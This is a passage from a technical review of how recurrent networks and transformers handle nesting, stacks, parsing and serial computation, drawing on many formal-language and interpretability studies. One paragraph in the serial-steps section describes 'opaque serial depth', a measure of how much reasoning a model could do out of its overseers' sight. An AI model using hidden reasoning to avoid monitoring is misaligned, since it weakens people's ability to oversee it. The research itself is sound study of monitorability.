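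Delétang and colleagues also examined how the networks used their stacks, which is better evidence than scores alone. In the arithmetic task, the network pushed its intermediate result when a bracket opened, left the stack unchanged while reading numbers and operators, and popped the result when the bracket closed. On parity, which needs no stack, it never pushed anything.

The study became a standard reference for the idea that a network's memory determines its place on the hierarchy. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, objected that the hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject strings, whereas Delétang and colleagues had trained networks to turn one string into another. So they trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to give yes-or-no answers on 18 languages. In half of their attempts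 to make an incorrect string, they changed a few symbols in a correct one, so that networks could not succeed just by spotting gibberish.

The main limit held up in the new experiments. No network scored 100% on any language above the finite-state level except the language of strings with more 1s than 0s, which a counter can decide. Transformers again failed at parity, with a best score of 60%. Some rankings changed. Transformers did best on the language of strings whose first and last symbols match, averaging 99% against 60% for simple recurrent networks, which had been perfect in 2022. On the sorting task, the LSTM's best score was now below those of both other networks.

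The recurrent networks also reached about 95% accuracy on several languages that they should not be able to handle, including strings followed by their reversal. Many incorrect strings in the test were easy to reject, so these scores are less impressive than they look. On binary addition, the networks' only mistakes were accepting correctly formatted strings with the wrong sum. Butoi and colleagues did not test networks with a stack or tape, so the evidence for what a stack or tape adds still comes from the earlier experiments.

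### Why unlimited precision changes the answer

This seems to conflict with the theorem that recurrent networks are as powerful as Turing machines. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) proved the theorem for a network of fewer than 100,000 simple units, with no stack or tape attached.

The network stores a stack in the digits of one unit's activity. To push a 0, it divides the activity by 4 and adds 1/4. To push a 1, it divides by 4 and adds 3/4. An empty stack is zero, so pushing a 1 gives 0.75, and then pushing a 0 gives 0.4375. A value of 0.75 or more means the top item is a 1, and a value from 0.25 to 0.5 means it is a 0. To pop the 0, the network subtracts 1/4 and multiplies by 4, which restores 0.75. Two such stacks make a tape: one holds everything to the left of the reading head, and the other holds everything to the right. To move the head, the network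 pops a symbol from one stack and pushes it onto the other.

On real hardware this fails quickly, because every pop multiplies any error by 4. An error of 0.01 becomes 0.04, then 0.16, then 0.64. The codes for 0 and 1 are only 0.25 apart, so after three pops the network can no longer tell them apart. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that any form of learning would find them.

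Brains are noisy, and noise limits what a network can compute. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen proved that even arbitrarily small noise reduces networks like these, including networks of noisy spiking neurons, to the power of finite-state machines. Some common kinds of noise, such as Gaussian noise, weaken them further. Maass and Sontag showed that recurrent networks with such noise cannot reliably recognize the set of strings that begin with 0. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so each step carries a small risk of a jump large enough to erase the memory of the first symbol, and over a long enough string such a jump becomes almost certain.

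The noise theorems also concern strings of unlimited length, so they are an imperfect guide to brains. A slightly noisy circuit may hold one bit far longer than any sentence lasts. For brains, it is more useful to ask how much memory a task needs when nesting has a maximum depth.

### Nesting with a maximum depth

Suppose brackets come in k kinds and never nest more than m deep. The stack can be empty in one way, hold one item in k ways, hold two in k² ways, and so on, which makes

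1 + k + k² + ... + k^m

possible contents. With two kinds of brackets and a depth of three, that is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. A finite-state machine with one state for each of the 15, plus one for strings that have already gone wrong, handles every such string, however long. Butoi and colleagues included exactly this language. Their best simple recurrent network scored 100% and their best LSTM 98%, with no stack attached. The transformer reached 82%, although transformers can in principle handle brackets of limited depth.

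However, there are soon too many possible stacks to give each its own unit. If the "brackets" are 100,000 different words and the depth is still three, there are about 10^15 possible stacks.

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) proved in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* that a recurrent network can work with far fewer hidden units. For nesting up to depth m, an LSTM needs at most 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units, and a simple recurrent network at most twice that. The term ⌈log₂ k⌉ is the number of bits needed to label one of k kinds, which is 17 for 100,000 words. At a depth of three, the LSTM therefore needs at most 3 × 3 × 17 − 3 = 150 units, and the simple network at most 300.

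The saving comes from building a stack inside the hidden state. Hewitt and colleagues divided the LSTM's memory into m slots, one for each level of nesting. An opening bracket makes the write gate open only at the first empty slot, and a closing bracket makes the keep gate erase the last full one. The output gate reveals only the top item, which lets the network predict which closing bracket may come next. A simple recurrent network needs twice the space because it has no gates. At every step it prepares two versions of the stack, one for a push and one for a pop, and the incoming symbol erases the wrong one.

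No other design could use much less memory. A full stack can have k^m different contents, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. Any memory must distinguish all of them, which takes at least m × log₂ k bits, or about 50 bits in the example with 100,000 words. This lower bound also applies to brains, if they perform the same task.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the size given by their formula on sequences with 2 to 128 kinds of brackets and maximum depths of three or five. After 20 million symbols of training, the networks predicted closing brackets with an error below 0.01%, even on sequences up to twice as long as those in training. With 128 kinds and a depth of five, a full stack has about 34 billion possible contents. Training could have covered only a tiny fraction of them, so the networks must have learned something more general than a list of states.

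### Do people need a stack?

People rarely nest clauses even three levels deep. *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses* (Karlsson, 2007) analyzed 119 sentences with multiple nested clauses from seven European languages. The deepest had three levels and were all written, and multiple nesting was practically absent from speech. The textbook type, "the rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", did not occur.

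Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings*, automatically parsed more than 500 million sentences in 17 languages and found no sharp limit on how deeply clauses sit inside one another. This does not contradict Karlsson's limit, because they did not separate nesting from clauses added at the end, as in "the dog chased the cat that caught the rat that ate the malt". Such a sentence can go on forever without a listener having to keep anything open, so it needs no stack. Some of the deepest examples also came from garbled text, such as badly processed tables.

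Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The language faculty that wasn't*, conclude from limits like these that people need no special mechanism for recursion. In their view, people learn nested constructions piece by piece, with the same abilities they use for other sequences. They point to simple recurrent networks that learned small artificial languages containing nested clauses. People soon make mistakes as nesting deepens. The networks, which had no stack, also got worse with depth, even though nobody had imposed a limit on them.

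A comparison of German and Dutch gives more direct evidence against a plain stack. In certain German constructions, the nouns and verbs pair up in nested order, while in the Dutch equivalents the pairs cross. With two levels of embedding, people found the Dutch sentences easier, and the networks showed the same pattern. A single stack handles nesting but not crossing, so if people relied on one, the German sentences should have been easier.

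George Miller and Noam Chomsky, by contrast, argued in 1963 that a speaker's grammar allows unlimited nesting but limited memory keeps people from using most of it. Similarly, the method for multiplying on paper works for numbers of any length, but few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. Christiansen and Chater reply that fixed memory limits cannot easily explain why people's ability to handle nesting varies with their language and education and improves with training. This is a good objection to a fixed limit, but it is weaker if people have a stack that they learn to use better with practice.

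A maximum depth of three does not show whether people use a small stack or a list of states, because both can produce the same behavior. Which is more plausible depends largely on what people have to remember about each open clause. To make a verb agree with its noun, they only need to remember "singular" or "plural", so k is 2 and a list of 15 states is enough. To understand who did what to whom, they have to remember which noun is waiting for its verb, so k is closer to the size of their vocabulary. No brain could learn a separate state for every combination of three nouns. It needs some way to store each noun separately and keep track of their order, though that need not be a stack in the strict sense.

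The networks without an attached stack are therefore weaker counterexamples than they appear. Hewitt and colleagues showed by construction that a simple recurrent network can organize its hidden state as a stack, so we can infer little about how a network remembers from the lack of an attached one. A better test would withhold some combinations of open items during training and present them later. A learner with a separate slot for each level should handle the new combinations immediately, while one that had memorized a list of states should fail.

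## Attention and layers: handling nesting without recurrence

A recurrent network carries a single hidden state, while a transformer keeps a separate set of numbers for each token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) it has read. When the transformer reads a closing bracket, the numbers for the matching opening bracket are still available. The transformer therefore doesn't need a stack to store open brackets, but it does need a way to find the right one.

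### How attention finds a token

At each position, a transformer computes three short lists of numbers from what it currently holds there. The query represents what the position needs to find, the key represents what other positions can find it by, and the value is the information it passes on. To score another position, the network multiplies the query with that position's key, number by number, and adds up the products. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

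weight of j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

The output is the average of the values, weighted in this way.

For example, in the string ( [ ] ), the last bracket has to find an opening round bracket. In the keys below, the first number is 1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, and the second is 1 for round and −1 for square. The query is (2, 2), and each token's value is its position.

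| Token | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.964 | 1 |
| [ | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.018 | 2 |
| ] | (−1, −1) | −4 | 0.0003 | 3 |
| ) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.018 | 4 |

The output is about 1.07, close to the position of the right bracket. With a query of (4, 4) it would be about 1.001.

The same search fails on (( )). Both opening brackets have the same key, so they get the same weight, and the output is about 1.5, which is neither bracket's position. The keys can differ only if they include information about nesting, which an earlier layer has to supply. Each layer runs several searches in parallel, called attention heads, and then passes the result at every position through a small feedforward network. The next layer works with the updated numbers. Attention also ignores word order, so designers usually add a position code to each token.

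### Working outward from the innermost pairs

*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) proves that transformers can handle any number of bracket kinds if nesting has a maximum depth, and gives two designs that do so.

The first design starts with the innermost pairs. In each layer, every unmatched bracket finds the nearest unmatched bracket on the side where its partner should be. If the two form a pair of the same kind, the network marks both as matched. If one opens and the other closes but their kinds differ, it records an error. The string ([()]) takes three rounds:

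| Layer | Brackets still unmatched afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | ( [ ] ) |
| 1 | ( [ ] ) |
| 2 | |
| 3 | none |

The search skips matched brackets by giving each bracket a score. For a search to the left, the score is the bracket's position divided by the length of the string, with 1 subtracted if the bracket already has a match. Every unmatched bracket then scores higher than every matched one, and the nearest unmatched bracket scores highest. The design uses "hard" attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring bracket.

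Handling a maximum nesting depth of D takes D + 1 layers, including one for the final verdict. The string's length doesn't affect the number of layers, because each layer matches all the available pairs at once, so a thousand pairs side by side take no more layers than one. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a similar design for one kind of bracket and a depth of two, which also matches the inner pairs before the outer ones.

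The second design needs only two layers, whatever the maximum depth. The first layer computes the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After `([]`, the depths are 1, 2 and 1, so it finds the round bracket at the start, which would also be on top of a stack. This works because the last bracket to raise the depth to its current level must still be open.

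*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that, to check whether brackets are correctly nested, a one-layer transformer must hold more numbers per position as the input gets longer, even with only two kinds of brackets and a depth of two.

The memory the two-layer design needs per token doesn't grow with depth, but the design keeps that memory for every token, while a recurrent network has a single state. This is why the design seems to beat the lower bound on memory from the previous section. Its running time grows with the square of the string's length, and longer strings require numbers with more digits to tell positions apart.

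Yao and colleagues also trained transformers on such brackets. The transformers were nearly perfect on strings much longer than those in training when each position was coded as its number divided by the length of the string. They generalized poorly with either of two standard position codes. The choice of code may partly explain why Butoi and colleagues' transformers did less well on these brackets. A listener could not use the successful code because it requires knowing the sentence's length in advance.

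### A bracket circuit in a trained network

These designs show what suitable weights could do, but training may produce something else. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made trained networks easier to examine by forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other unit frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

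One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark, using a search much like the one above. One unit detects opening quotation marks and supplies the key. A second unit, which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, supplies the value. The last token has a constant query, so it retrieves the type of mark that opened the text.

The bracket circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or, if the list sits inside another list, with two. It has three steps:

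1. A unit becomes active at every opening square bracket.
2. An attention head averages this activity over the context. Its query is almost zero, so all tokens get nearly the same score and the same weight. The average serves as the network's estimate of depth.
3. A second head applies a threshold. If the average is high enough, the network predicts two closing brackets.

The simplified circuit has only seven units and four connections, and its weakness is easy to calculate:

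| Tokens in the context | Average with 1 opening bracket (flat list) | Average with 2 opening brackets (nested list) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

No fixed threshold separates flat from nested lists at every length. A threshold of 0.15 would separate them at 10 tokens, but at 100 tokens the nested list reaches only 0.02, so the network would close it with a single bracket. Lowering the threshold to 0.015 would correct that mistake but make the network treat the short flat list as nested.

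Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. On long nested lists, the model predicted a single bracket, and its errors followed the declining activity of the depth unit. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list.

The long-list failure also appeared in dense models of similar ability, so sparse training did not cause it. The dense models may not use the same circuit, since any method that relies on the proportion of opening brackets would fail this way. All these models were small, and larger ones may count better.

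A network that averages could still recover the count of 2 if it also had the number of tokens, by multiplying 0.02 by 100. The trained circuit skips this step but works well enough when the lists have similar lengths. It also doesn't subtract closing brackets, so it doesn't measure how many brackets are still open.

### Removing a "stack depth" signal

Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, tested whether a network uses its record of depth. Singh trained a one-layer transformer to predict which brackets could come next in strings of 2 to 50 symbols, and it learned to do this perfectly. A simple linear classifier, used as a probe, could then read the current depth from the network's hidden states. This does not show that the network used this information, because information can be present without affecting the output.

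To check this, Singh took the direction w that mattered most to the probe and removed it from every hidden state h:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

The share of strings on which the network made no mistakes fell to nearly zero. Removing random directions had no effect, but this is a weak control because a random direction in a 64-dimensional space overlaps little with anything the output depends on.

The collapse in whole-string accuracy also exaggerates the damage, because a single wrong prediction makes the whole string count as wrong. A network that gets 95% of its predictions right, with independent errors, will complete only about 8% of 50-symbol strings without a mistake. Accuracy at individual positions fell much less. Singh removed the direction just before the network computed its output, so the experiment shows that the output depends on the depth signal but not how the network produces that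 signal.

The experiment also doesn't show that the network has a stack, because one counter per kind of bracket is enough for every language tested. One language had a single kind of bracket. The others had up to eight kinds, which could interleave freely as long as each kind balanced separately, so even ([)] was legal. Singh's "stack depth" is the value of such a counter.

A test for a stack would need two kinds of brackets that must nest properly. An experimenter could change the network's record of the innermost open bracket from round to square and see whether the network then predicts a square closing bracket.

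### Parsing when the phrases have no brackets

Brackets mark where each unit begins and ends, but most phrases in ordinary sentences have no such marks. A context-free grammar describes phrases with rules that replace one symbol with several, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase". Machines with a stack can recognize exactly the languages these grammars produce.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) designed difficult grammars of this kind. The hardest have seven levels, with only three symbols on each level below the root. Every symbol expands into two or three symbols of the next level, so a string can have up to 3^6 = 729 symbols, all of them 1s, 2s or 3s. Phrase boundaries are often unclear. In one grammar, 331 can be a complete phrase, but so can 33, with the 1 starting the next phrase. They estimate that about one random string in 10^60 is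 legal.

Transformers the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned these grammars well. Given the first 50 symbols of a string, they could usually complete it without breaking a rule. They had 86 million weights, whereas a network with about 100,000 weights could learn a grammar of English derived from annotated text.

The usual way to parse such strings is dynamic programming, which solves small problems first and stores the answers. The program records which symbols could have produced each stretch of the string. Suppose an A can be a B followed by a C. If positions 1 to 4 could be a B and positions 5 to 9 a C, then positions 1 to 9 could be an A. The number of possible trees grows exponentially with length, but the program doesn't have to list them because it works out each stretch only once.

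Allen-Zhu and Li found two signs of something similar in their networks. First, probes could identify the phrases that each symbol belonged to, although the networks were never shown these phrases in training. On the hardest grammar, the probes were right 93% to 100% of the time in one of the better networks, depending on the level, compared with 45% to 71% in an untrained network. The information about a phrase was available right at its end. Second, the end of one phrase tended to attend to the end of the phrase before it. In the example, position 9 would attend to position 4, where the program would have to look up the B.

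This is good evidence that the networks combine small phrases into larger ones, but weaker evidence for full dynamic programming, which also stores candidate phrases that turn out to be wrong. The probes tested only for phrases in the correct tree, and Allen-Zhu and Li did not remove the phrase information to see whether performance suffered.

They also trained a network with the same number of layers and units to fill in missing symbols, using context from both sides. It did worse on the largest phrases, and they suggest this is because a network can usually guess a missing symbol from its neighbors without parsing the whole string. So the training task can affect how much structure a network learns, even among networks of the same size.

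Each level of these grammars has its own symbols, so no symbol can occur inside another copy of itself. Allen-Zhu and Li call the grammars recursive, but in this reference's terms, the networks learned hierarchy with a fixed depth, not recursion.

### How parsing develops during training

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) followed this process during training with a smaller grammar. The grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols per level, and each symbol can expand in two ways into a pair or in 16 ways into a triple. These rules allow 1,872 tree shapes. The shape made only of triples has about 10^16 possible sentences, far too many to memorize. The networks had to predict the last symbol of a sentence.

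The inside-outside algorithm is the best possible method for predicting a missing symbol. Its inside pass works upward from the symbols and computes how likely each type of phrase is to produce each stretch of the sentence. Its outside pass works back down and uses the rest of the sentence to rule out phrases that fit their own stretch but not the whole. Together, the two passes give the probabilities for the missing symbol.

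Parley found four stages, and tested the networks on sentences made only of triples:

| Stage | What the network uses | Training step examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | the two preceding symbols, without knowing whether they belong to a pair or a triple | 1,024 |
| 1b | the same symbols, after recognizing that the previous phrase was a triple | 16,384 |
| 2 | two levels of rules | 262,144 |
| 3 | all three levels | 2,097,152 |

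By Parley's formulas, the network in stage 1a is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely symbols. In stage 1b this number falls to 2, because the network no longer confuses pairs with triples.

By the final stage, the two passes were visible in networks of 6 and 12 layers. Probes could identify the largest phrases by the middle of the network, and the prediction of the last symbol improved over the second half. When every sentence had the same tree shape, three layers were enough for three levels of rules, and each layer added one level. When the shape varied, three-layer networks never reached the final stage, even after about ten million steps. According to Parley, the minimum is probably four layers. Working out the shape seems to require extra layers, although failed training runs cannot prove this.

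Not all transformers learn in such clear stages. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained small transformers to predict every symbol rather than only the last, and the models improved on all parts of a grammar at the same time. But in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) found that when transformers learn to track variables in computer code, frequent local patterns dominate early training and long-range links appear later and abruptly. The order of learning probably depends on the task as well as the architecture.

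*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that d attention layers followed by 5d + 7 feedforward layers are enough for a transformer to handle grammars with d levels. For seven levels, that is 7 attention layers and 42 feedforward layers. In this construction, each attention layer gathers the parts of a phrase, and a lookup table of rules is used to identify the phrase, so the network moves up one level per attention layer. The feedforward layers at the end compute which words can come next.

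In an earlier construction, the number of layers grew with sentence length, which can be exponential in the number of levels. The strings of Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, have 7 levels and 729 symbols. A finite-state machine would also need exponentially many states.

But the new design has a separate attention head for every tree shape, so a grammar with 1,872 shapes would need 1,872 heads in each layer. The proof excludes recursive grammars, and it doesn't show that training would find these weights or that d layers are necessary. The two-layer design of Yao and colleagues handles brackets of any fixed depth, because brackets mark the tree structure explicitly and no parsing is needed.

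### Expressions deeper than those in training

Networks that do well at the depths they trained on often fail at greater ones. Zhiyuan He (2026), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, trained transformers to evaluate logical expressions such as "(1 or 0) and 1", written with each operator after its inputs. Length here means the number of operators, and depth means the number of levels in the expression's tree. In one experiment, the training expressions had at most five operators. The share of correct answers on new expressions, where guessing gives 50%, was:

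| Depth | Length 5 | Length 6 | Length 7 | Length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 66% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 57% | 56% |
| 6 | – | 64% | 54% | 53% |
| 7 | – | – | 48% | 53% |

Across all the lengths tested, up to 14, accuracy had an average correlation of −0.92 with depth but only −0.21 with length. From this He concludes that depth is the main obstacle. The top row suggests that length matters more than the correlation implies. Training included depth 4, yet accuracy at that depth fell from 100% to 70% with just two extra operators. It then leveled off, and a correlation over many lengths barely reflects a sudden drop like this.

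In the main experiments, the networks were trained on expressions nested up to five levels deep. At depth 12, they got 52% of logical expressions right, which is close to guessing, and their accuracy on arithmetic was near zero by depth 8. A method that repeatedly simplified the innermost parts of an expression and fed the result back in still got 67% of logical expressions right at depth 12.

He argues that transformers fail because each layer can resolve only one level of nesting, and because they lack a stack. In one network, the right answer tended to emerge in later layers for deeper expressions. But if the number of layers were the main limit, networks with more layers should have handled deeper nesting. Networks with four and eight layers never differed by more than one percentage point at any depth. The method they learned in training therefore seems to have failed before they ran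 out of layers.

The missing stack is also an incomplete explanation. The expression (((1 or 0) and 1) or 0) and 1 has a depth of four, but someone can evaluate it from left to right in four consecutive steps, remembering only the latest result. A fixed number of layers also limits how many consecutive steps a network can take, so the experiment does not separate the need for a stack from the need for more steps.

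Schulz and colleagues separated length from depth more clearly. They trained a small transformer on nested parentheses and gave it two kinds of long partial strings. One kind added completed pairs at the same depth, and the other kept opening new parentheses. The correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in every case. The network's errors stayed small when completed pairs were added but grew as the nesting got deeper. Very deep strings are rare in such a grammar, so the network saw few of them in training.

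GPT-5.1 Instant, a now outdated language model, was also tested on ten arithmetic problems. It solved all five long but shallow problems and two of the five with a nesting depth of seven. The "Thinking" version, which works through a problem before answering, solved all of them. This test is too small to show much about large models.

### Bounded and general solutions

A bounded solution and a general one can give identical answers on every training example but differ on longer or more deeply nested inputs. The layer-by-layer design of Yao and colleagues works for strings of any length, but each level of nesting needs its own layer. With only enough layers for three levels, it leaves the outermost pair of a four-level string unmatched. The bracket circuit in the OpenAI models fails even at a depth of two if the list is long enough.

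A general solution applies the same operation at every level, and its internal numbers stay distinct for different cases as the input grows. The two-layer design comes close. With some additional assumptions, such as giving the network the length of the string, Yao and colleagues can extend it to unlimited depth, and only the number of digits in its internal numbers has to grow. With any fixed number of digits, the design is bounded too, but it would still work on far longer strings than a network is ever likely to read.

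The failures at greater depths are thus not good evidence that transformers cannot handle deep nesting. Schulz and colleagues suspect that some setting of the weights would let even their two-layer network handle very deep nesting, but that training does not find it. Little in training favors that setting if a shortcut does equally well on the examples.

An experimenter can find out which kind of solution a network has learned by testing depth and length separately, both beyond the training range. Finding the circuit is better still, because it shows where to look for failures. Few people would have thought to test a depth-two nested list by adding items, and the same models would have passed a test of short lists.

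## Serial steps: what loops and written-out reasoning add

A transformer that matches nested brackets from the inside out runs out of layers if the nesting is too deep. The same can happen in any task where each step needs the result of the one before. In a single pass, each layer uses only the output of the layers below it, so a transformer with 32 layers can do only 32 rounds of computation in sequence. A longer input increases the work each layer does in parallel, but it does not add layers.

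In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a model's "opaque serial depth" as the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. They propose it as a measure of how much reasoning a model could do unseen. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), this depth is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer if written reasoning counts as readable and hidden states do not.

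### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Computer scientists study this limit with circuits of logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates test whether more than half are on, which lets the circuits count.

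*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) builds on an earlier proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. The proof assumes that the number of digits in the network's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Making the network wider does not lift this limit. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) proves that such transformers, whether narrow or wide, can solve exactly the problems in TC0 if enough blank symbols follow the input.

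The cup game with five cups is the standard example of a task that probably lies outside TC0. A theorem from the 1980s shows that if TC0 contained the game, it would also contain everything that circuits of two-input gates can compute when their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers doubt this, but nobody has disproved it. So the claim that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can play the game at every length rests on a conjecture. The claim also leaves open how long a list of swaps a given transformer can handle.

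### Eight updates in three rounds

Like linear recurrent networks, a transformer can merge neighboring updates in pairs, then merge the results, instead of applying them one at a time.

Three cups, each with a ball under it, go through eight swaps: 1–2, 2–3, 1–3, 1–2, 2–3, 2–3, 1–2 and 1–3. Each swap can be written as three digits that give the new places of the balls under cups 1, 2 and 3. For example, swapping cups 1 and 2 is 213.

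| Round | Updates left |
|---|---|
| (start) | 213, 132, 321, 213, 132, 132, 213, 321 |
| 1 | 312, 312, 123, 231 |
| 2 | 231, 231 |
| 3 | 312 |

In the first pair, the ball under cup 1 moves to 2 and then to 3, the ball under cup 2 moves to 1 and stays there, and the ball under cup 3 moves to 2. The pair therefore combines into the single update 312. After three rounds, the one remaining update sends a ball from cup 1 to cup 3. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 updates take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

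This works for every finite-state machine, because each input symbol can be treated as a table that gives the next state for every current state, and two such tables combine into one of the same size. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that transformers can use this method, but their construction needed different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal found a single set of weights that works at every length if the network repeats a block of layers about log₂ n times. A version without repetition takes 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers for up to about 262,000. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000 because they do not round log₂ n up to a whole number.

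They also trained transformers on a version of the five-cup game with 60 possible arrangements. Each doubling of the list required 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. According to their fitted lines, 6 layers can follow about 23 updates and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven updates.

### When pairing fails

Pairing helps only if the combined updates stay simple. A machine with 20 bits of memory has about a million states, so each of its tables has about a million entries. No finite table is enough for a machine with an unlimited stack. Even a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input's length is probably too few for some problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit.

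Other problems need few layers but a lot of space. To determine whether a path connects two points, Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer finds all pairs of points at most two links apart, then four, then eight, by looking for a midpoint each time. They calculate that 80 layers could handle 2.1 billion points. But the construction would need about 10^28 blank symbols, one for every combination of start, midpoint and end.

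A network also has to learn the shortcut. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of up to 16 layers to simulate 19 finite-state machines on sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate. In one task, a walker moved left or right along a row of squares with a wall at each end. Some attention heads in the trained networks located the last wall the walker had reached, much as in the team's mathematical construction.

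Training was unstable, though, and the solutions were brittle. On parity, accuracy fell when strings had an unusual number of 1s, which suggests that the networks had counted the 1s and memorized which totals were odd. Accuracy also fell on longer strings. LSTMs made no errors in either test.

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, 2026) found in more than 200,000 training runs that transformers need far more data than recurrent networks to track a state, even at the sequence lengths used in training. The transformers seemed to learn a separate solution for each length, whereas the recurrent networks could use what they learned at one length for all the others.

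Building the pairing into the architecture helps. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) trained a model with this design on lists of 4 to 18 permutations, and it made few mistakes on much longer lists, in tests of up to 180 permutations.

### States that move up through the layers

Mozer and colleagues argue that limited depth also causes problems in ordinary language. If a transformer updates a state step by step, each new state depends on the previous one, so it has to appear in a higher layer. After enough updates, no layers are left. Even before that, the lower layers cannot use the current state because it is in a layer above them.

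Their example is a story about Fred, who takes the day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, and it gave advice for a river bank. Then they asked whether he would find an ATM at this bank, and it answered that he very likely would.

Mozer and colleagues explain this with an earlier experiment on a different model, Gemma 2. In its lower layers, the representation of "bank" mixed both meanings, and only the higher layers represented it as a riverbank. When the model processes later words, its lower layers cannot use that higher-layer result. They start again from the usual association between banks and ATMs, and the model may reach the right meaning too late to change the answer.

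The argument is sound, but the example does not fit it well. Gemini had already written "river bank" in its first answer, so even the lowest layers could have found the right meaning in the text. The model also sometimes answered correctly, and Mozer and colleagues say that newer models are much less prone to this mistake.

They also acknowledge two ways a network could use fewer layers. It may learn the pairing shortcut, or it may split the state into parts. For example, a transformer that follows two characters can store their locations separately, so it can track one character's moves without first processing the other's.

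### Loops over depth and loops over steps

Many designs add recurrence to a transformer, and Mozer and colleagues sort them by where the loop runs:

| Direction of the loop | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | sends the same inputs through the same layers again | looped transformers |
| Step | passes a state to the same layer at the next input | Mamba, DeltaNet |
| Depth and step | passes the result of a high layer to a low layer at the next input | feedback transformers |

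They also sort designs by whether the network reads a whole block of text per turn of the loop, reads one token per turn, or takes several turns over each token.

A loop over depth alone does not let a network track a state indefinitely. Running a block of 12 layers four times gives a 48-layer transformer in which some layers share weights. All the inputs move up through the layers together, so if the state after the first update is ready in layer 1, the state after the second is ready in layer 2 at the earliest, and the network runs out of layers after 48 updates. Combining updates in pairs would raise this limit but not remove it, so the number of loops still has to grow with the length of the input.

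A loop over steps avoids this problem because the state returns to the same layer. But a loop with a linear update has the limits described in the section on recurrence. According to Mozer and colleagues, a network can track every kind of state indefinitely only if it has to process its inputs one after another during training.

### Three ways to add serial steps

Running a transformer a fixed number of times is no better in principle than giving it a larger fixed number of layers. From this, He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, conclude that extra computation lifts the limit only if the number of serial steps grows with the input. Filler tokens, such as rows of dots, do not help, because the network processes them side by side with everything else. Three other methods do add serial steps:

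| Method | What goes back into the network | What each turn adds |
|---|---|---|
| Looping layers | the hidden states at all positions | one pass through the looped block |
| Feeding back a state | one hidden state, as the next input | one pass through all layers |
| Writing a step | one token, as the next input | one pass through all layers |

*To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) describes how looped models keep their intermediate results as internal numbers and refine them on each pass. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, a looped transformer ran its single layer once for each swap in a list of swaps. After training on lists of 2 to 10 swaps, it got 90.6% of lists with 11 to 19 swaps completely right, while an ordinary seven-layer transformer that used about as much computation in training got 28.1%. On 20 to 40 swaps, the looped network got only 4.6% and a larger looped network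 got 35.1%. On 40 to 80 swaps, every network was close to zero. The result also depended on giving each swap its own symbol. When short sentences described the swaps instead, the looped network got at most 0.3% of the lists with 11 to 19 swaps right.

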